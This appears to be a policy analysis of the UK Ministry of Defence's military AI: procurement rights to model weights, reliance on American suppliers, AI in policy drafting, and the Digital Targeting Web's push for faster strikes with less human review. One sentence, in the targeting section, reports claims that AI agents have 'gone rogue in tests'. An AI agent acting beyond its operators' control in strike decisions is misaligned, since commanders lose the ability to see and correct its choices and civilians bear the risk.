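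Suppose the Army buys a model that finds armoured vehicles in drone video. In summer trials it finds 90 of every 100 vehicles, so it passes its tests and enters service. Six months later, with snow on the ground and the enemy using a new kind of camouflage netting, it finds only 60. JSP 936 requires the Army to monitor the model's performance, so someone should notice the drop.

Repairing the model is harder. An engineer would normally train the existing weights further on pictures of snow and netting, mixing in the original data so that the model keeps its old abilities. If the contract gives the MOD no right to the weights or the training data, neither its own staff nor a rival company can do this. The MOD must then pay what the supplier asks, withdraw the model, or keep using one that misses four vehicles in ten. If the supplier has gone out of business, only the last two options remain.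 The 24-hour updates in Dstl's ANVIL project suggest that the technical work can be quick when users have the access they need.

CSIS recommends contract clauses that secure rights to data and models, let the MOD change supplier and make companies disclose what their products depend on. But a small AI company's model weights may be its most valuable possession, so if the MOD insists on owning them, prices will rise and some of the firms it wants to attract will stay away. A narrower clause might be enough, requiring the supplier to leave a copy with a third party, who releases it if the supplier fails or refuses to maintain the model.

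Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing, which JSP 936 already requires, but somebody has to carry out the tests at the speed of the new contracts. The MOD has launched an AI Model Arena, which tests models in realistic missions with varied inputs and hostile interference. CSIS supports it but says that it is not permanently established and that there is no defined way to use its results in monitoring after deployment. In the example above, the Army could use those results to see how far the model had declined. The ministry has also developed a "How to buy AI" course, but CSIS judges that current training cannot keep up with the volume of purchases to come. Without enough testers and trained buyers, compulsory tests will either delay purchases through the three-month route or become a formality.

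Taskforce RAID, the £100 million AI taskforce whose exemptions Drone Wars UK reported, takes the search for speed further. Drone Wars UK objects that the MOD is putting speed ahead of ethical scrutiny. The harm depends on which controls the taskforce can skip. Skipping a slow business case for office software would do little harm, but the committee that approves investments also rules on major ethical risks under JSP 936. If a project can bypass that committee on financial grounds, the MOD needs someone outside the project to review its ethics at another stage.

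### Dependence on American suppliers

Cole and Wilkinson also warn that Britain relies on American technology while some policymakers doubt that the United States is a trustworthy ally. They report worries in Westminster that Americans might have a "kill switch" to disable systems that British forces depend on. In September 2026 the government nevertheless announced a new partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy.

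The MOD does depend on American technology companies. Google is providing the Secret cloud, and a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Defence Equipment and Support* (2025) confirms that the MOD's equipment agency uses OpenAI models through Microsoft. The minister said that such use is subject to the ministry's security and AI policies. Those policies offer some reassurance against hacking, but they would not help if a supplier withdrew its service. This could happen without a secret switch, since a supplier could decline to renew a contract or Washington could tighten its export controls. Losing the cloud that holds classified data would be much worse than losing a tool for writing software, and the cloud would be harder to replace.

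The government has responded by backing British suppliers. CSIS describes a £500 million unit to support British AI companies and a March 2026 directive telling departments to prioritise UK suppliers. In December the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two winners of a scheme to back British AI firms. These measures may produce alternatives for particular jobs but will not end the dependence on American technology. The Defence Committee noted that the American government spends more than four times as much on AI as the British government, and advised against trying to match American scale. It also wanted British systems to work closely with those of allies, which is easier if they share American technology. The more realistic aim is to choose the few systems Britain must control itself and make sure it can move the rest to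 another supplier.

### AI in the ministry's own policy work

The MOD also uses AI to write and analyse policy. Thomas found through his FOI request that the department keeps no central record of this use, so it does not know how widely it has adopted AI.

Army Technology's *UK MoD using AI to help prepare defence review outcome* (2024) quotes a minister as saying that AI was helping officials to analyse more than 8,000 responses to the defence review, totalling over 2.2 million words. The minister added that AI was no replacement for human judgement. *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed*, also from Army Technology, reports that the government refused to tell the outlet which program officials were using, arguing that an answer would probably harm future strategy work and military operations.

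Software that summarises thousands of submissions can affect which arguments officials notice, even if people write every conclusion. Staff could note in a policy document which AI tool they used and for what, at least when it had sorted the evidence or drafted the text. A central log of every time someone used AI to tidy a paragraph would be excessive. With these notes, ministers would know when to ask for a second check, and the MOD would have some of the adoption figures it could not give the Defence Committee.

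## The Digital Targeting Web and the dispute over speed and human control

With the Digital Targeting Web, the MOD is trying to move AI from small trials into regular use, which the Commons committee said the ministry rarely managed. The programme alarms critics of military AI far more than maintenance or office software does, because its purpose is to find and strike more targets in less time.

The 2025 defence review promised about £1 billion for the Digital Targeting Web. According to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, the Defence Investment Plan of June 2026 committed £1.8 billion to it up to 2030. The MOD expects to spend another £17 billion on the web and its wider digital networks in the five years after that.

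### From sensor to strike

POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, describes the web as a series of connected systems. Sensors such as radars and drones detect possible threats. "Deciders" work out what a threat is and how to respond. "Effectors" then act, for example by firing a missile or jamming a radio.

Suppose a ground radar picks up what might be an enemy tank, as in one of POST's examples. The process would run roughly like this:

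1. Software combines the radar contact with other data and tells a commander that a reconnaissance drone is nearby. The drone confirms that there is a tank and where it is.
2. The software ranks the tank against other targets, according to the threat it poses and the aims of the mission, and matches it to a suitable weapon within reach.
3. Staff check the strike against the rules for the operation. These include the rules of engagement, a list of sites that forces must not hit, and guidance on who may accept a risk to civilians.
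4. Someone with the necessary authority approves the strike, refuses it or asks for more information.
5. The weapon fires, and sensors look at the result to see whether another strike is necessary.

Software would carry out most of the steps up to the choice of weapon. The dispute is about how much of the legal checking and approval people will still do.

Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) set out the military case for speed in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a RUSI paper. They imagine a British force facing a Russian army with 170 drone crews and at least 40 headquarters, many of them moving or hiding. Forces can prepare a strike on a fixed site for days or weeks, but a mobile launcher may be gone before staff finish their checks. The Digital Targeting Web puts more emphasis on such fleeting targets. British targeting staff also learned their habits in counter-terrorism, where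 a busy day brought several strikes, while a large war could bring hundreds a day.

Tollast and colleagues also describe a drone that examines something a satellite has spotted and sends the coordinates straight to an artillery unit, with no human involvement. They present this as something the technology makes possible, not as a British plan.

Asgard, the Army's part of the web, is the clearest working example. The Army took a prototype to NATO's Exercise Hedgehog in Estonia in May 2025, and the MOD said that work that had taken hours or days now took seconds or minutes. An exercise can measure speed fairly well, but it is much weaker evidence about mistakes, because nobody is firing at a real enemy hiding among real civilians. The difference between seconds and minutes also matters a great deal, because a person can study a drone image in five minutes but not in five seconds.

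In January 2026 the MOD named 26 companies, including Anduril, Helsing and Leonardo, that will develop software for Asgard over four years. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* calls the products "autonomous targeting systems", while the MOD calls them "decision-supporting capabilities". The tender, as Drone Wars UK summarises it, fits the MOD's wording better because it covers data integration, ready-made models, applications, battlefield computing and expert services, none of which is a weapon. But software that determines which targets a commander sees, and in what order, strongly influences what the commander approves.

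### What the MOD told suppliers

In March 2026 the team behind the web held an industry day for companies that might build it. RUSI's researchers quoted slides from the event in their August paper, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in November on slides it had obtained under FOI law. The principles in the slides included "automation by default, human by exception" and "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". The slides also included a goal that Tollast and colleagues quote without the figures, as "XX targets in XX time".

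The Bureau gave the first phrase as "autonomous by default", which sounds closer to a weapon that picks its own targets. "Automation" could mean that, but it could equally mean converting file formats or moving a radar track between networks without anyone retyping it. "Human by exception" normally means that a person steps in only when the software flags a problem. That is unobjectionable for converting files, but it contradicts what the MOD tells the public if it applies to approving strikes.

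The slides for suppliers do not show which meaning the MOD intends. They do not override JSP 936 or the rules of engagement, and slogans are common in presentations to industry. Tollast and colleagues found that British targeting policy still rests on older documents, and one senior policymaker told them it was "nothing fundamentally different" from policy in recent decades. But the slides are good evidence of what the team asked companies to design for. If engineers treat human involvement as the exception, they may leave no time or screen space for it, and adding it later would be expensive.

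The MOD's published guidance to suppliers, the *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026*, is more careful. It tells companies to "assume automation; prove trust", and asks for permanent audit trails and software that can explain its outputs. In its example of a future battle, AI ranks the targets and human operators validate the results against the rules of engagement. It also says that humans must remain in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this means that people will not take the decisions. The intended meaning is almost certainly that the AI will not, but the error matters because companies will use the document to design their systems.

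Other official and semi-official statements leave more room for automation. Barrientos's *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention* reports that the armed forces minister, Al Carns, suggested exceptional circumstances might justify removing people from targeting decisions. Doing so would not necessarily breach the MOD's policy, because "context-appropriate" involvement sets no minimum at the moment of attack.

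Retired General Sir Richard Barrons, who helped write the 2025 defence review, gave evidence in July 2026 at the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on the Defence Investment Plan* (2026). In passages quoted by Drone Wars UK, he said he would rather call the Digital Targeting Web a "digital kill web". He described a database and secure cloud "managed by AI" and "supervised by clever people", which would help rank targets and allocate them to weapons. Supervising a system gives people less direct control than approving each strike, though Barrons no longer speaks for the MOD.

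Drone Wars UK also reports plans to deploy AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without a new instruction for each step. It points out that such agents have gone rogue in tests. If agents are used, the person who approves a strike may never see the choices that led to it.

### Can safeguards make targeting faster?

RUSI has criticised the web for being hard to deliver and for its approach to safeguards. *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, from October 2025, is mostly about delivery. The web had no end state and no defined outcomes, so it would be hard to judge success except by saying that the forces were "more" integrated than before. The command in charge could coordinate the Army, Navy and Air Force but had little authority to compel them. Dedicated money would not arrive until 2027, the year the MOD had promised the finished web. Companies would have to work in the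 hope of later payment, which again favours large firms.

Ministers have given some details. In *Military Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Pollard (2026) said that the first version of the web, due in 2026, would digitise selected targeting processes. The MOD has also set up an office to coordinate the work. But according to UK Defence Journal's *UK digital targeting web minimum product due this year* (2026), Pollard also said that the web was not a traditional procurement programme. RUSI's complaint about vague outcomes is therefore still reasonable.

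RUSI nevertheless thinks the web is worth building. Most of the necessary technology already exists in separate systems, and connecting them could save staff a lot of analysis. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, which RUSI published in November 2026, finds "strong foundations" and significant progress, but recommends more authority, published technical standards and exercises at a realistic scale.

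Tollast and colleagues discuss safeguards further in the August paper, writing that the slide about tempo "fundamentally misunderstands the purpose of safeguards", which by their nature slow a process down. They compare the slide's claim to expecting friction to speed up a moving object. Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales supported the research, and Leonardo is also an Asgard supplier, so the criticism does not come from people hostile to the industry.

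The comparison with friction is slightly too strong. If software checks a target against the list of protected sites in a second, and a clerk used to take ten minutes, both the safeguard and the whole process have become faster. Good testing before a war might also let commanders act on the software's advice with less hesitation. The MOD could defend "accelerate tempo" on those grounds, but "not constrain it" would be much harder to defend, because a legal check is only useful if it can sometimes stop or delay a strike.

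The slide also reflects a disagreement inside defence. Some practitioners told RUSI's researchers that they doubted the need for such rigorous legal and ethical safeguards, since Britain's enemies do not feel bound by them. MOD policy leads said they wanted more speed and capacity "while maintaining quality". If a programme counts targets per day and has no equally prominent measure of quality, staff will probably focus on the number they have to report. In 2025 RUSI wanted the web to have measurable goals. "XX targets in XX time" is measurable, but it rewards volume even when the strikes achieve little. Tollast and colleagues warn that fast, scattered strikes could wear an enemy down without defeating it.

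### How many people would it take?

Critics often say that people cannot meaningfully review targets at the pace AI makes possible. Arithmetic helps show when this is true. The table is based on 1,000 targets a day, with one reviewer for each target and no breaks.

| Minutes per target | Reviewer hours per day | People needed, working eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 3 |
| 10 | 167 | 21 |
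| 30 | 500 | 63 |

Real targets arrive in bursts. By some reports, the United States carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of its war with Iran in February 2026, or 75 an hour. If each took ten minutes to review, 13 people would have to be reviewing at all times. One European general has spoken of identifying 3,000 targets a day, which at the same rate would need 63 people working eight-hour shifts.

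These are not large numbers for a country fighting a major war, so volume alone does not rule out careful human review. But the MOD would have to decide to pay for it, and these systems are attractive partly because they need fewer targeting staff. Reviewers would also take time to train, and the MOD already struggles to recruit specialists.

Adding reviewers helps with the volume of targets but not with speed, because each check still takes as long. If a missile launcher will drive away in three minutes, a ten-minute review comes too late. Commanders must then let the launcher go, check less, or do part of the checking in advance. They might establish that an area contains no civilians and approve strikes there on certain kinds of vehicle for the next few hours. This could work on open farmland with a clear front line, but it would be reckless in a town.

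Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) makes the legal objection that an army that deliberately cuts the time available to verify targets and assess civilian harm cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for missing the precautions the law requires. This seems right, and it leaves room for real emergencies. A crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile did not choose its deadline in the way a headquarters does when it sets a quota of targets.

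### Ten incidents a day

Drone Wars UK argues that if AI lets a force strike 1,000 targets in a day, even a 1 per cent failure rate could cause ten incidents of civilian casualties a day. The 1 per cent rate is an illustration, not a measurement. There would be ten incidents only if every failure harmed civilians, and some failed strikes would hit decoys, empty ground or the wrong military vehicle. If one failure in five harmed civilians, there would be two incidents a day. But the calculation also leaves out strikes that hit the right target and still kill people nearby.

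The underlying point about volume is stronger than the figure. Even if AI makes each strike more precise, civilian deaths may not fall if the number of strikes rises. For example, a force that strikes 200 targets a day and gets 2 per cent of them wrong makes four bad strikes a day. If AI let it strike 1,000 a day and halved the error rate to 1 per cent, it would make ten. It would need an error rate of 0.4 per cent to get back to four.

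Drone Wars UK also says that more strikes will "inevitably" mean more civilian casualties. That does not always follow, because the risk depends heavily on where the strikes land. A thousand strikes on trenches in empty countryside could endanger fewer civilians than fifty in a city. But it is reasonable to expect more civilian casualties in a war in populated parts of Europe, and the MOD has to show how it would prevent them.

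### The Minab school strike

Critics most often cite a US strike in the war with Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Drone Wars UK. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military site, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years. US forces were using Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-supported targeting software.

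Drone Wars UK draws on a Bloomberg investigation that relied on anonymous officials, who said staff had reassessed and approved more than a thousand potential targets in days. Such work took weeks or months in earlier conflicts. Some staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence, but people familiar with the contracts said the government was mainly responsible for data quality. Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. More than six months after the strike, the Pentagon had not published its own findings.

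On this account, people supplied old information, hurried the review and assumed that the software would catch mistakes; AI did not choose the school by itself. A person "in the loop" of the British web could make all of those errors too. Spending ten minutes on the target file would not have saved the school if the file held only old pictures. The British web therefore needs someone responsible for getting a recent image before a strike on a fixed site, and a rule that the strike waits until they have it. This rule would constrain tempo, contrary to the slide's instruction to suppliers.

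Critics at a Washington hearing in September made much the same argument as British campaigners, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### What outsiders can check

The MOD has been fairly open about the general design of the web. It has published its guidance to suppliers and named the Asgard companies, and ministers have answered questions in Parliament. The MOD says much less about individual projects. Drone Wars UK's list of 26 AI programmes, which the group believes is the first of its kind, includes Startle for the Navy, a virtual assistant for the crews of future combat aircraft, and Castle for cyber warfare. The MOD refused to give any details about three of the programmes, Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon, all of which belong to the Air Force.

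The names of those three programmes don't show what they do, so they are not evidence of anything sinister, and the MOD may have good reasons to protect the technical details. The ministry could still say whether each programme helps to select targets and what ethical risk rating it has under JSP 936. An enemy would learn very little from that, and Parliament would at least know which programmes to ask about.

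The gap in records of civilian harm is more serious. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) links Britain's plans to the MOD's failure to record such harm, and a study done for the ministry supports this criticism. According to Airwars, a group that documents civilian casualties, the study found that Britain had no adequate system for tracking, investigating and responding to civilian harm. Existing arrangements had fallen into disuse, did not suit modern warfare or could not be scaled up for a larger war. The MOD released a summary but will not publish the full study, which dates from November 2025.

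Without those records, nobody can say whether the true failure rate is 0.1, 1 or 5 per cent. Neither the MOD nor its critics could prove whether the web had made British strikes more or less accurate. The MOD could partly remedy this before any war by publishing, after each exercise, how many targets the software proposed, how long people spent on each, how many they rejected and how many of the approved ones turned out to be wrong.
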